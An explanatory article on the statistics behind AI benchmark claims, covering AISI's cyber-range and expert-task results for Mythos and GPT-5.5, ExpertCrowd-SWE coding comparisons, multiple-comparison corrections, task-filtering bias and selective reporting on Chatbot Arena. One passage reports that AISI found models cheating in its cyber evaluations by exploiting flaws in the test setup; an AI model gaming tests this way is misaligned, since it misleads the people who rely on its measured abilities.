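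A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the newer Mythos finished three of ten attempts, while every other model had finished none of ten. Fisher's test gives p = 0.21 for this range alone. A version that adds up successes across both ranges, but compares attempts only within each range, gives p = 0.07 for the newer Mythos against GPT-5.5. This slightly strengthens the case that Mythos was more reliable on these two ranges, although two simulated networks are a small sample.

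### Three attempts out of 105

AISI also tests models on a suite of 95 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the highest level, expert, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI put the uncertainty at ±8.0 and ±8.7 points.

The published percentages imply that there were 21 expert tasks. OpenAI's system card also gives pass@5, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. At expert level this was 90.5% for GPT-5.5 and 71.4% for GPT-5.4, or 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. Five attempts at each of 21 tasks make 105 attempts per model. The averages of 71.4% and 68.6% then correspond to 75 and 72 successful attempts, so GPT-5.5 led by three.

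The ± figures are probably single standard errors. The system card gives the 90.5% a margin of ±12.9 points, which is 1.96 standard errors for 19 successes out of 21. It also gives GPT-5.5's average over single attempts as 66.7% ± 15.9, a margin about twice as wide as ±8.0. If ±8.0 and ±8.7 are standard errors, the 95% ranges extend about 16 and 17 points either way. A reader who took ±8 for a 95% margin would think the result twice as precise as it is. The standard error of the difference, without the benefit of pairing, is

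√(8.0² + 8.7²) = 11.8 points

The gap of 2.8 points is about a quarter of that.

The order of the two models also changed between reports. AISI's April report on Mythos gave it an expert average of 73%. The system card gave GPT-5.5 66.7%, second among the models AISI had tested. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 led Mythos by 71.4% to 68.6%. Even within the system card, GPT-5.5 came second on single attempts and first on pass@5. Reruns, corrected scoring or changes to the models could each explain these shifts, and with standard errors of 8 points, even small effects could be enough.

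Later expert scores may not be comparable with these. For its July comparison with open-weight models, AISI used a subset of 70 tasks. Only eight were at expert level, so each of those is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

### Two versions called Mythos Preview

The Mythos that finished three of ten attempts and the one that finished six were different checkpoints (versions saved during training) with the same name. Epoch AI calls them the "early" and "April" versions. AISI's May results are for the April version. Anthropic's partners also received that version, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains. AISI's first report therefore tested a weaker version than the one partners had.

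"GPT-5.5 has caught up with Mythos" could thus be a fair summary of the April results and a misleading one in May, even if GPT-5.5 never changed. AISI adds in its May post that a later version of the same model can change its estimates considerably. But comparing the two Mythos versions, which succeeded in 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts, gives the same p-value of 0.37, so The Last Ones alone doesn't establish that the newer checkpoint is better. The first completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence that it is.

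GPT-5.5's total went from one to two to three, and the May post does not explain the last increase. OpenAI had given AISI two checkpoints, one representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests, so the version tested may have changed. Chance alone would also be enough to explain the increase. A model with a true success rate of 20% would finish one, two or three of ten attempts 77% of the time. Testers should give the checkpoint and test dates next to each score, and say whether the runs are new, so that readers can tell these cases apart.

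### What two successes settle

Governments and companies wanted to know how long they had to prepare for other models with cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release one, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. The GPT-5.5 result arrived within a month of the announcement.

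One genuine success is enough to show that a second developer's model can finish this simulation. That claim needs no confidence interval, and the attempt that succeeded before GPT-5.5's launch had already established it. Ranking Mythos above GPT-5.5 requires knowing the difference between their success rates, and ten attempts each give little information about that difference. A success also doesn't show that the two models have similar capabilities overall, which was what Anthropic's estimate concerned.

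Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. GPT-5.4 finished none of its ten attempts, but its true success rate could still have been as high as 31%, which is above GPT-5.5's observed 20%. Fisher's test gives p = 0.47 for the difference between the two models. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. Such a model would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, so ruling out a dangerous ability takes many more attempts than demonstrating it.

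An existence claim holds only if the success is genuine. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal through a flaw in the test setup, the scoring program may record a success that would not carry over to a real network. When the claim rests on two completed attempts, checking those two transcripts is more useful than running a hundred more attempts.

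### From "second to solve" to "matches"

In its summary of the GPT-5.5 evaluation, AISI claimed only what the results could support, calling the model "one of the strongest" it had tested and the second to solve one of its simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* used similar wording.

Other outlets drew stronger conclusions. The Decoder wrote in its headline that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, although its article mentioned that the gap on expert tasks was within the margin of error. The completed attempts cannot show that the two models are equal, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 44 points in Mythos's. Axios wrote that GPT-5.5 had "outperformed" Mythos on the shorter tasks, based on a difference of three attempts out of 105. Two weeks later, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities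 advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, also used "outperformed", this time for the newer Mythos.

The headline of Schneier (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also narrows the claim to one skill. AISI's tests cover a wider set of skills, and Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that still leaves room for higher scores.

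Epoch's own analysis gives better evidence for a ranking, at least for exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found the newer Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). It concluded that Mythos was much better at this skill. Many of the first tests had been too easy to reveal the gap, which showed up on newer tests with hundreds of harder problems. Epoch also found that the early Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5, so the reporters who wrote "matches" may have been right about the version AISI had tested. The index includes AISI's results, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

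### Long tasks and the token cap

For its May post, AISI used the shorter tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI says these estimates have several weaknesses. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few experts on them. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and also the sixth once AISI raised the limit on how much text a model could process.

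The upper error bars in the post are large because the models succeed at nearly all the tasks. AISI can tell that they handle its longest tasks, which take up to 12 hours, but it has no harder tasks to test where they begin to fail. Even if a model solves six out of six tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate starts at 54%.

The limit was 2.5 million tokens per task, tokens being the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI keeps the limit low because without it, success rates are so high that no time horizon can be calculated, and results from different years would be harder to compare. As a result, the scores understate what the models can do. For the other results, AISI allowed 50 million tokens on the expert tasks and 100 million on the ranges, and scores were still rising at those limits. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,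 which AISI published about its two ranges, also found no plateau.

A fixed limit can also affect the ranking, because recent models benefit more from extra tokens and some models cost more per token. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos very precise per token, but that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A buyer with a fixed budget and a government worried about the worst case could therefore reasonably rank the two models differently.

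### A gap that a dozen runs can show

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. In results AISI published in December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's record would differ significantly from Sol's even if Sol had made only two attempts (p = 0.02). A few runs can establish a difference this large between two models on a given task.

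The two Astra models tie at 100%, with exact confidence intervals that start at 74% and 72%. Time and cost distinguish them better. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) counts only completed runs. That is fair if the others stopped because of a technical fault, but it would overstate the success rate of a model that had run out of time. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user can get from them.

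### What secrecy costs readers

AISI publishes outlines of its ranges, and sample sizes for many of its tests, but not the tasks themselves. Security is a strong reason to withhold them. According to OpenAI, the ranges contain weaknesses common in working systems, so a full description with solutions could serve as instructions for an attack. Publishing the tasks would also let future models train on the answers.

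Readers therefore have to trust AISI that the tasks were sound and the successes genuine. That is easier because AISI has no model of its own to sell. But AISI could publish a table of numbered, unnamed tasks with each model's successes out of five, which would reveal nothing about how to attack a network. Readers could then compare the models task by task, which the averages of 71.4% and 68.6% do not allow, and see which scores had changed between April and May.

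## A 53-to-41 split on 100 coding tasks

ExpertCrowd-SWE, a November 2026 test of coding agents, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. It does publish task-by-task comparisons, which AISI's averages don't include. Each task is a change request for a real software project, such as a database engine or a compiler, written by an engineer who knows the code. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Opus did better on 53 tasks and Astra on 41, and they tied on six.

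The test comes from Toptal, a commercial network of freelance engineers and other specialists. ExpertCrowd is its platform for training and improving AI models, according to Toptal's *ExpertCrowd and HUD Collaborate to Advance AI Training and Evaluation* (2026). Toptal therefore benefits when people believe that models still have much to learn from experts, which is the message of its headline about a second test, *Top-MC Benchmark Released, Exposes Frontier Model Limitations in Management Consulting* (2026). Toptal has no obvious interest in whether Opus or Astra comes first, unless one of their makers is a customer.

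Seven models attempted every task five times. A grader runs a weighted list of checks on the finished code and gives partial credit between 0 and 1. A run that fails a must-pass check can't get full credit. On some tasks, a run scores zero if it breaks a basic condition, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests. A model's score on a task is the average of its five runs.

### The paired bootstrap

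Opus leads Astra by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.7. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated the interval with a paired bootstrap, which uses the 100 tasks as a stand-in for the larger pool they came from:

1. Subtract Astra's score from Opus's on each task. The average of the 100 differences is 3.6 points.
2. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear two or three times, and about 37 won't appear at all.
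3. Average the differences for the tasks drawn, counting repeated tasks repeatedly.
4. Do this 2,000 times and sort the 2,000 averages.
5. Discard the lowest 50 and the highest 50. In the usual version of the method, the remaining range is the 95% interval.

The method is paired because each draw picks a task along with both models' scores on it, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

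The interval contains zero, so a different set of 100 similar tasks could plausibly have put Astra ahead. It also contains 9, which would be a large lead. Vrdoljak and colleagues' phrase "statistically tied" therefore means only that the test did not establish a difference between the two models.

Readers can roughly reproduce the interval from other published figures. The separate 95% margins are 4.7 points for Opus and 5.5 for Astra, so the standard errors are 2.4 and 2.8. The two models' task scores have a correlation of 0.42. The standard error of the difference is then

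√(2.4² + 2.8² − 2 × 0.42 × 2.4 × 2.8) = 2.8 points

and the 95% margin is 5.5 points, close to half the width of the bootstrap interval. This also implies that the differences on single tasks have a standard deviation of about 28 points. The 25 points assumed for the Rails and office tasks was therefore realistic, if slightly optimistic for two rivals from different companies.

### The permutation test and the sign test

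A permutation test starts by assuming that the two models are interchangeable, so a difference of +30 on a task was just as likely to be −30. The tester randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

With three tasks, you can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the differences are +30, +10 and −5, for a total of 35. The eight possible combinations of signs give totals of 45, 35, 25, 15 and their negatives. Four of the eight are at least 35 from zero, so p = 0.5. Chandrahas's software tries every combination for up to 12 tasks. A hundred tasks have about 10³⁰ combinations, so Vrdoljak and colleagues used a random sample of 20,000 and got p = 0.20.

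The sign test on the 53–41 split gives a similar p-value, about 0.26. But it counts only which model won each task, so a lead of half a point has the same weight as a lead of 50. On the hardest task, an export function for a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%, so a win there means almost nothing. But Opus and Astra differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, eight in Opus's favour and six in Astra's.

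For other pairs of models in the same test, the two methods disagree. The last column in this table is the ordinary sign test.

| Comparison | Average lead | Paired 95% interval | Wins–ties–losses | Sign-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 | −1.4 to 9.7 | 53–6–41 | 0.26 |
| Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.1 | 20.8 | 16.9 to 25.3 | 82–5–13 | below 0.001 |
| Fable 5.1 over Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.5 | 1.6 to 10.5 | 63–3–33 | 0.003 |
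| Gemini 3.8 Flash over Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.5 | 3.0 to 11.0 | 50–6–43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.0 | −2.2 to 3.5 | 64–4–32 | 0.001 |

Qwen beat DeepSeek on twice as many tasks as it lost, which is very unlikely to be chance, yet its average lead is only one point. DeepSeek's wins must therefore have been almost twice as large as Qwen's on average. Gemini won only slightly more tasks than Qwen, but its wins were larger, so it has a clear lead in average score even though the sign test shows no significant difference. As with the office tasks, whether the win count or the average score is the better summary depends on the user, but a tester should choose one before seeing the results.

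### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

The paired interval for the difference between Fable 5.1 and Gemini lies entirely above zero, even though their separate 95% intervals overlap (42.8% to 50.2% for Fable 5.1 and 35.7% to 44.3% for Gemini). Many readers compare two models by checking for this overlap, and here they would miss the difference.

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their margins, here 3.7 + 4.3 = 8.0 points. Requiring a gap that large is too strict even for models tested on unrelated tasks, because both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. The correct margin for unrelated tasks is √(3.7² + 4.3²), or 5.7 points. These models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task reduces the margin to about 4.5 points. The observed gap of 6.5 points exceeds both of these margins, even though the intervals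 overlap.

Error bars that don't overlap can mislead too, if they leave out a major source of uncertainty. Vrdoljak and colleagues also publish intervals for run-to-run variation alone, which are 65.4% to 69.2% for Opus and 62.2% to 65.2% for Astra. Opus is probably better on these particular 100 tasks, but the intervals don't show that it would lead on others. They don't account for the choice of tasks, which was a source of uncertainty two to ten times as large as run-to-run variation for every model.

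### Which gaps 100 tasks can resolve

If the differences between two models' scores vary across tasks as much as those between Opus and Astra, the observed gap on 100 tasks has to exceed about 5.5 points to be significant. The true gap has to be about 8 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If Opus's true lead is 3.6 points, the test had only a one-in-four chance of detecting it, and a tester would need about 480 tasks to raise that chance to 80%.

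The gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is so large that 100 tasks were more than enough to show it, and about ten would probably have been enough. But the result applies only to this kind of task, graded this way. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, another coding test with 100 tasks, Opus scores 39.3% and Fable 34.7% on the stricter measure, a gap of 4.6 points instead of 20.8, even though Fable ran at a lower effort setting there. Fable also ranks ahead of Astra in Epoch's software engineering index, although Astra beat it by 17.2 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. More tasks from Toptal's engineers would narrow the interval around 20.8 but wouldn't explain why the gaps on other tests are so different.

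Opus also has a small lead over Astra on two other tests. In Snorkel's results, Astra scored 36.8%, 2.5 points behind Opus. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, Opus scored 45.5% and Astra 42.8%. Together, the three tests are modest evidence that Opus has a real but small advantage on difficult coding work, since three tests of equal models would all put the same one ahead a quarter of the time.

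One rule in ExpertCrowd-SWE could account for the whole lead. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output length. This happened to 27 of Opus's runs and apparently to none of Astra's. Suppose each of the 27 had counted as zero instead of making way for a new run with Opus's average score. Opus would then lose

27/500 × 67.3 = 3.6 points

which is exactly its lead. This is a harsh assumption, because an unfinished run may still have earned partial credit. But a user who pays for a run that never finishes would not regard it as missing data.

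Opus and Astra also differ in consistency, which the averages don't show. Opus got full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with Astra's 36, but Astra got full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with Opus's nine. On a task drawn at random from this set, a single run by Opus got full credit 26.6% of the time and one by Astra 23.4%. This doesn't quite support the suggestion by Vrdoljak and colleagues that someone who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's consistency. Consistency helps mainly when users have learned which kinds of task Astra can do. Astra's speed is a more straightforward advantage, with a median of 36 minutes per run compared with 80 for Opus.

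### Correcting for many comparisons

Seven models form 21 pairs. If a tester compares every pair at the usual 5% threshold, some differences may look significant by luck, even if all the models are equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The figure would be 26% if the six comparisons were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

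The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. In the simulation, it reduced the 19% to 4%. The Holm correction offers the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by m, the second by m − 1, and so on down to 1 for the last. If an adjusted value is below the one before it, the tester raises it to match.

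Vrdoljak and colleagues applied the Holm correction to the comparisons of Opus with the other six models. The comparison with Astra had the largest p-value of the six, so its multiplier was 1 and the p-value stayed at 0.20. The other five p-values remained below 0.001.

The paired intervals in the table have no such correction, which matters for Fable's lead over Gemini. The interval for that lead implies a p-value of about 0.004, probably the 17th smallest among the 21 pairs. Holm would therefore multiply it by 5, giving 0.02, which is still significant, while Bonferroni would multiply it by 21, giving 0.09, which is not. Whether Fable belongs in a higher tier than Gemini thus depends on the correction, although Holm is the better choice because it is less strict but protects against false positives just as well.

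Mandujano Reyes recommends one statistical model for all the systems at once, instead of a separate test for each pair. It is a mixed model, which describes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system + subject + question + noise

The system term is a fixed effect, a number estimated for each language model. The method treats the subject and question terms as random effects, or draws from a larger population, as Miller does with questions. The question term has the same effect as pairing because it accounts for how hard each question is for all the models. When Mandujano Reyes first left it out and kept only the subject term, the standard error of a comparison was 1.57 points instead of 1.30, about the same as without pairing. The method also works with incomplete data, such as the one ExpertCrowd-SWE task for which Gemini has no valid run.

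The real data came from six small, older open models answering 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The models' scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. An overall test showed that the six were not all equally accurate (p = 0.0005). Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

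| Claim that survived correction | Lead in points | Mixed model with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 over Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | Significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 over Yi-6B | 3.8 | Just misses (0.0034, threshold 0.0033) |

None of the three is about adjacent models in the ranking. No model differed significantly from the one directly below it, even before correction, so the published order of first to sixth was mostly guesswork despite nearly 1,500 questions. The margin was still about half as wide as the one from ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks, because a single right-or-wrong answer is much noisier than an average of five runs with partial credit.

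A mixed model with a term for each task's author might also widen the intervals for ExpertCrowd-SWE. Only 17 engineers wrote the 100 tasks, about six each, and one engineer's tasks may favour the same language model because they involve similar code and grading habits. If authorship accounted for 10% of the variation in the differences, the design effect would be about 1.5 and the margin of error on Opus's lead would grow from 5.5 to 6.8 points.

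### Choosing the tasks that a model fails

Before submitting a task, each author ran it five times on Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. Toptal then selected the final 100 from the tasks that passed review, based on their difficulty for current frontier models. Difficult tasks keep scores away from the maximum, but the choice of models for measuring difficulty can bias the comparison.

Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks. A tester runs only A on them, keeps the 40 tasks it fails and drops half of the 60 it solves.

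| Candidate tasks | In the pool | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 40 | 20 |
| Only A solves | 20 | 10 |
| Only B solves | 20 | 20 |
| Neither solves | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

A now solves 30 of the 70 tasks (43%) and B solves 40 (57%), so two equal models score 14 points apart. If the tester had instead kept only the tasks that at least one model failed, each model would have solved 20 of 60, and they would still be tied.

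Large experiments have found the same effect. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language tests with 18 models. Filtering lowered scores for nearly all the models tested, but most for those built from the same base model as the filter. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal questions that a model could answer from the options alone, until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20% that way. GPT-5.6 still scored 52% on the remaining questions.

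Using several models to filter tasks helps. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ranked groups of candidate tasks by the average score of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the selection didn't disadvantage only one company's model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, kept only questions that at least one of seven models got wrong, then checked for bias by repeating the selection without one model and testing that model on the result. The ranking stayed the same except for two models that had been within a point of each other.

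If the trials on Opus 5 influenced which tasks were kept, they probably put Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 at a disadvantage, because both come from the same company as Opus 5 and may share its weaknesses. On an unfiltered set, Opus 5.5's lead over Astra might then be larger and Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 smaller. But Vrdoljak and colleagues don't say which models they used for the final selection, so the direction of any bias is uncertain. They could settle this by publishing the models' average scores on the rejected tasks.

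Selection for difficulty also changes what 67.3% means. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only the examples a model fails can remove whole skills it has already mastered from a test. All these models would probably score higher on a company's ordinary change requests, and the gaps between them might be smaller. Selecting hard tasks can also let in faulty ones, because a grader that rejects correct work makes a task look hard. Toptal's engineers had to investigate any task on which Opus 5 scored zero, but a partly faulty grader would not trigger that check.

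### What 24 public tasks let outsiders check

Toptal has released 24 of the tasks with their software environments, graders and results. Outsiders can rerun the models, check whether the graders enforce requirements that the requests omit, and write alternative solutions to see whether the graders accept them. But 24 tasks are too few to confirm the ranking, because the margin of error on the difference between Opus and Astra is about 12 points either way.

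How much such checks reveal about the other 76 tasks depends on how Toptal chose the 24, which the paper doesn't explain. If Toptal chose them at random and outsiders found all 24 sound, as many as ten of the other 76 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. That would be much better than SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken. If Toptal released the tasks it thought were best, checking them would reveal little about the rest.

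The two parts at least come from similar sources. All but two of the 100 tasks are new changes to open-source projects, without added code. SWE-Bench Pro's public set also comes from open-source projects, but its private set comes from 18 companies' proprietary code, according to Scale Labs. An outsider therefore learns less about that private set by studying the public one.

Toptal could show how similar the two parts are by publishing every model's average on each. For a model whose scores vary as much as Opus's, a random split would often produce a gap of up to 11 points, so only a larger gap would suggest that the 24 public tasks are unusually easy or hard. The averages could also help show whether future models had trained on the public tasks. If a future model scored 15 points higher on those 24 than on the other 76, and the models of 2026 had shown no such gap, contamination would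 be the most likely explanation.

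## Results from benchmarks that readers cannot see

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it quoted a research executive at Cognition as saying that the model delivers "state-of-the-art performance on our internal testing benchmark". Unlike Toptal's results, the quote includes no score, number of tasks or named rival, so readers cannot calculate anything from it.

OpenAI printed similar statements from three other companies and also reported scores on several internal tests of its own.

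| Source | Claim for Astra | Compared with | Tasks, runs, error margin | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | State of the art on an internal testing benchmark | No named model | None given | Sells the coding agent Devin, which offered Astra from launch day |
| Jane Street | State of the art on internal coding benchmarks, and better "trading intuition" | GPT-5.6 Sol, for trading only | None given | Trading firm that uses Astra for coding |
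| Harvey | Significantly better at complex legal tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | None given | Sells AI software for legal work |
| Higgsfield AI | Up to 20% fewer tokens on creative work | "Other models we've tested" | None given | Sells AI tools for creative work |
| OpenAI | 50.0% on internal design tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol (47.4%), Fable 5 (35.8%) | None given | Makes the model |

Harvey's statement and the second half of Jane Street's compare Astra only with OpenAI's previous model. They may give existing customers good reasons to upgrade, but they aren't evidence of how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini. Higgsfield's "up to" figure is the largest saving, and readers can't work out the average from it.

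OpenAI's own figures are more specific, but nobody can judge how much the gaps mean without knowing the number of tasks. Astra's lead of 2.6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance if there were 100 pass-or-fail design tasks, but it would be statistically significant if there were 5,000.

The companies have a reason to test carefully. Cognition's customers, for example, will notice if it builds Devin on a poor model. But a company also gains publicity from appearing in a launch announcement, and OpenAI decides which statements to publish.

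The scores elsewhere in the announcement are less flattering to Astra than the quotations. On the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's published coding test, OpenAI lists Astra at 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 53.5%. Cognition's executive was apparently describing a different skill, checking finished software, so the two results don't conflict. But a reader who saw only the quotation would expect a clearer lead in coding than the published test shows. To its credit, OpenAI published these scores, along with an Intelligence Index on which three Claude models beat Astra.

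### Choosing which partners to quote

Suppose 20 partners each compare the new model with an equally good rival on ten decisive tasks. For any one partner, the chance that the new model wins 8–2 or better is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.055

and the chance that at least one of the 20 sees such a result is

1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ = 0.68

The maker would thus have an impressive and honest quotation about two times in three. There is a 46% chance that four or more partners would see the new model win 7–3 or better, enough for a set of four statements like OpenAI's. Even if the new model were slightly worse and won only 45% of decisive tasks, there would be a 43% chance that at least one partner would see an 8–2 win.

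Selection also makes a true result less informative. If the new model's true win rate on decisive tasks is 70%, a single partner has a 38% chance of seeing 8–2 or better, compared with 5.5% if the models are equal. Such a result from a partner chosen in advance is therefore seven times as likely if the new model is better. A maker that can choose among 20 partners' results would almost certainly find one of 8–2 or better if its model is better, but it would also find one 68% of the time if the models are equal. The result it quotes is then only about 1.5 times as likely if the new model is better.

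The figure of 20 is an assumption. A model maker could let readers make the correction by reporting how many partners ran a comparison and all their results, including the losses.

### Twenty-seven private versions of one model

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions at once and could keep the scores of the rejected ones private. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March.

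Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the top version probably had some luck. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing how rarely one of Cohere's models appeared in votes.

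LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of the criticism and points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap. The intervals do overlap, and the 17-point gap has a p-value of about 0.26. But the overlap doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits even when the scores differ only by chance.

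The main dispute was over how large the benefit can be. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points with 10 versions and about 50 points with 20. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had assumed. The two figures support this objection, since more versions should not produce a smaller gain unless the assumed differences changed.

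LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, which is equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes against an equal model. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. For a model that wins about half its votes, the standard error of the rating is

(400 / ln 10) × 2/√n = 347/√n

where n is the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, it is about 6 points. The best of 50 equal versions will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. With only 1,000 votes each, the site's present minimum, the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 22 points. Luck alone therefore explains a modest advantage, large enough to pass several close competitors but far below 100 points.

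*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, adds that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between versions. The operators argue that helping a company find its best version is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and that fresh votes remove the luck. But the version that voters like best may not be the one that people can use. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to please human judges. The site then added the version Meta had released for download.

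In its first reply, the site stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that this ignores the main problem, which is that a company can still choose which model to release after seeing dozens of private scores.

Some of the rules have since changed. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. To have a score listed before the public release, a company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

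Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but the present policy includes neither. New votes are still a good way to correct a score that was inflated by luck, provided they eventually outnumber the old ones. If a model is chosen because its first 2,000 votes were lucky, and it then receives 2,000 new ones, a score that pools them is still inflated by half the original amount.

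Singh and colleagues could detect all this because the site publishes part of its data and anyone can vote. Outsiders have no such way to count the private comparisons behind a quotation on a launch page.

### How many tasks make one point

Published indexes disclose much more than quotations do, even when many of their tasks are private. They usually give scores to a tenth of a point, but the number of tasks that one point represents varies greatly.

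GDPx comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that publishes a paid newsletter, and 14 specialised data companies that helped write its 206 tasks. In late November, Kan and colleagues reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 10.1% for Gemini 4 Neon. If all tasks count equally, one percentage point is about two tasks, so Carbon's 0.8-point lead over Neon is less than two tasks.

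Astra leads Fable by 2.9 points, or six tasks. If every task is pass or fail, the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points, or perhaps 2.7 with a paired comparison, so the lead is not significant. Astra's 8.4-point lead over Carbon is significant with either standard error. Kan and colleagues write that both Astra and Fable are decisively ahead of all other models, but Fable's 5.5-point lead over Carbon is significant only if pairing lowers the standard error to about 2.7 points.

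SemiAnalysis made the tasks very hard to leave room for future models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model at launch scored 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those two fields could not separate most of the models.

The Intelligence Index combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the size, weight and number of runs for each test in version 5.0 and identifies the private ones, which carry 60% of the weight. The last column of this table shows how many more tasks a model would have to solve in one test to gain a point on the whole index.

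| Test | Weight | Tasks | Private | Tasks per index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 15% | 91 | Yes | Uses Elo ratings |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | Yes | 131 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | No | 20 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | 132 | Yes | 8.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 10% | 66 | No | 6.6 |
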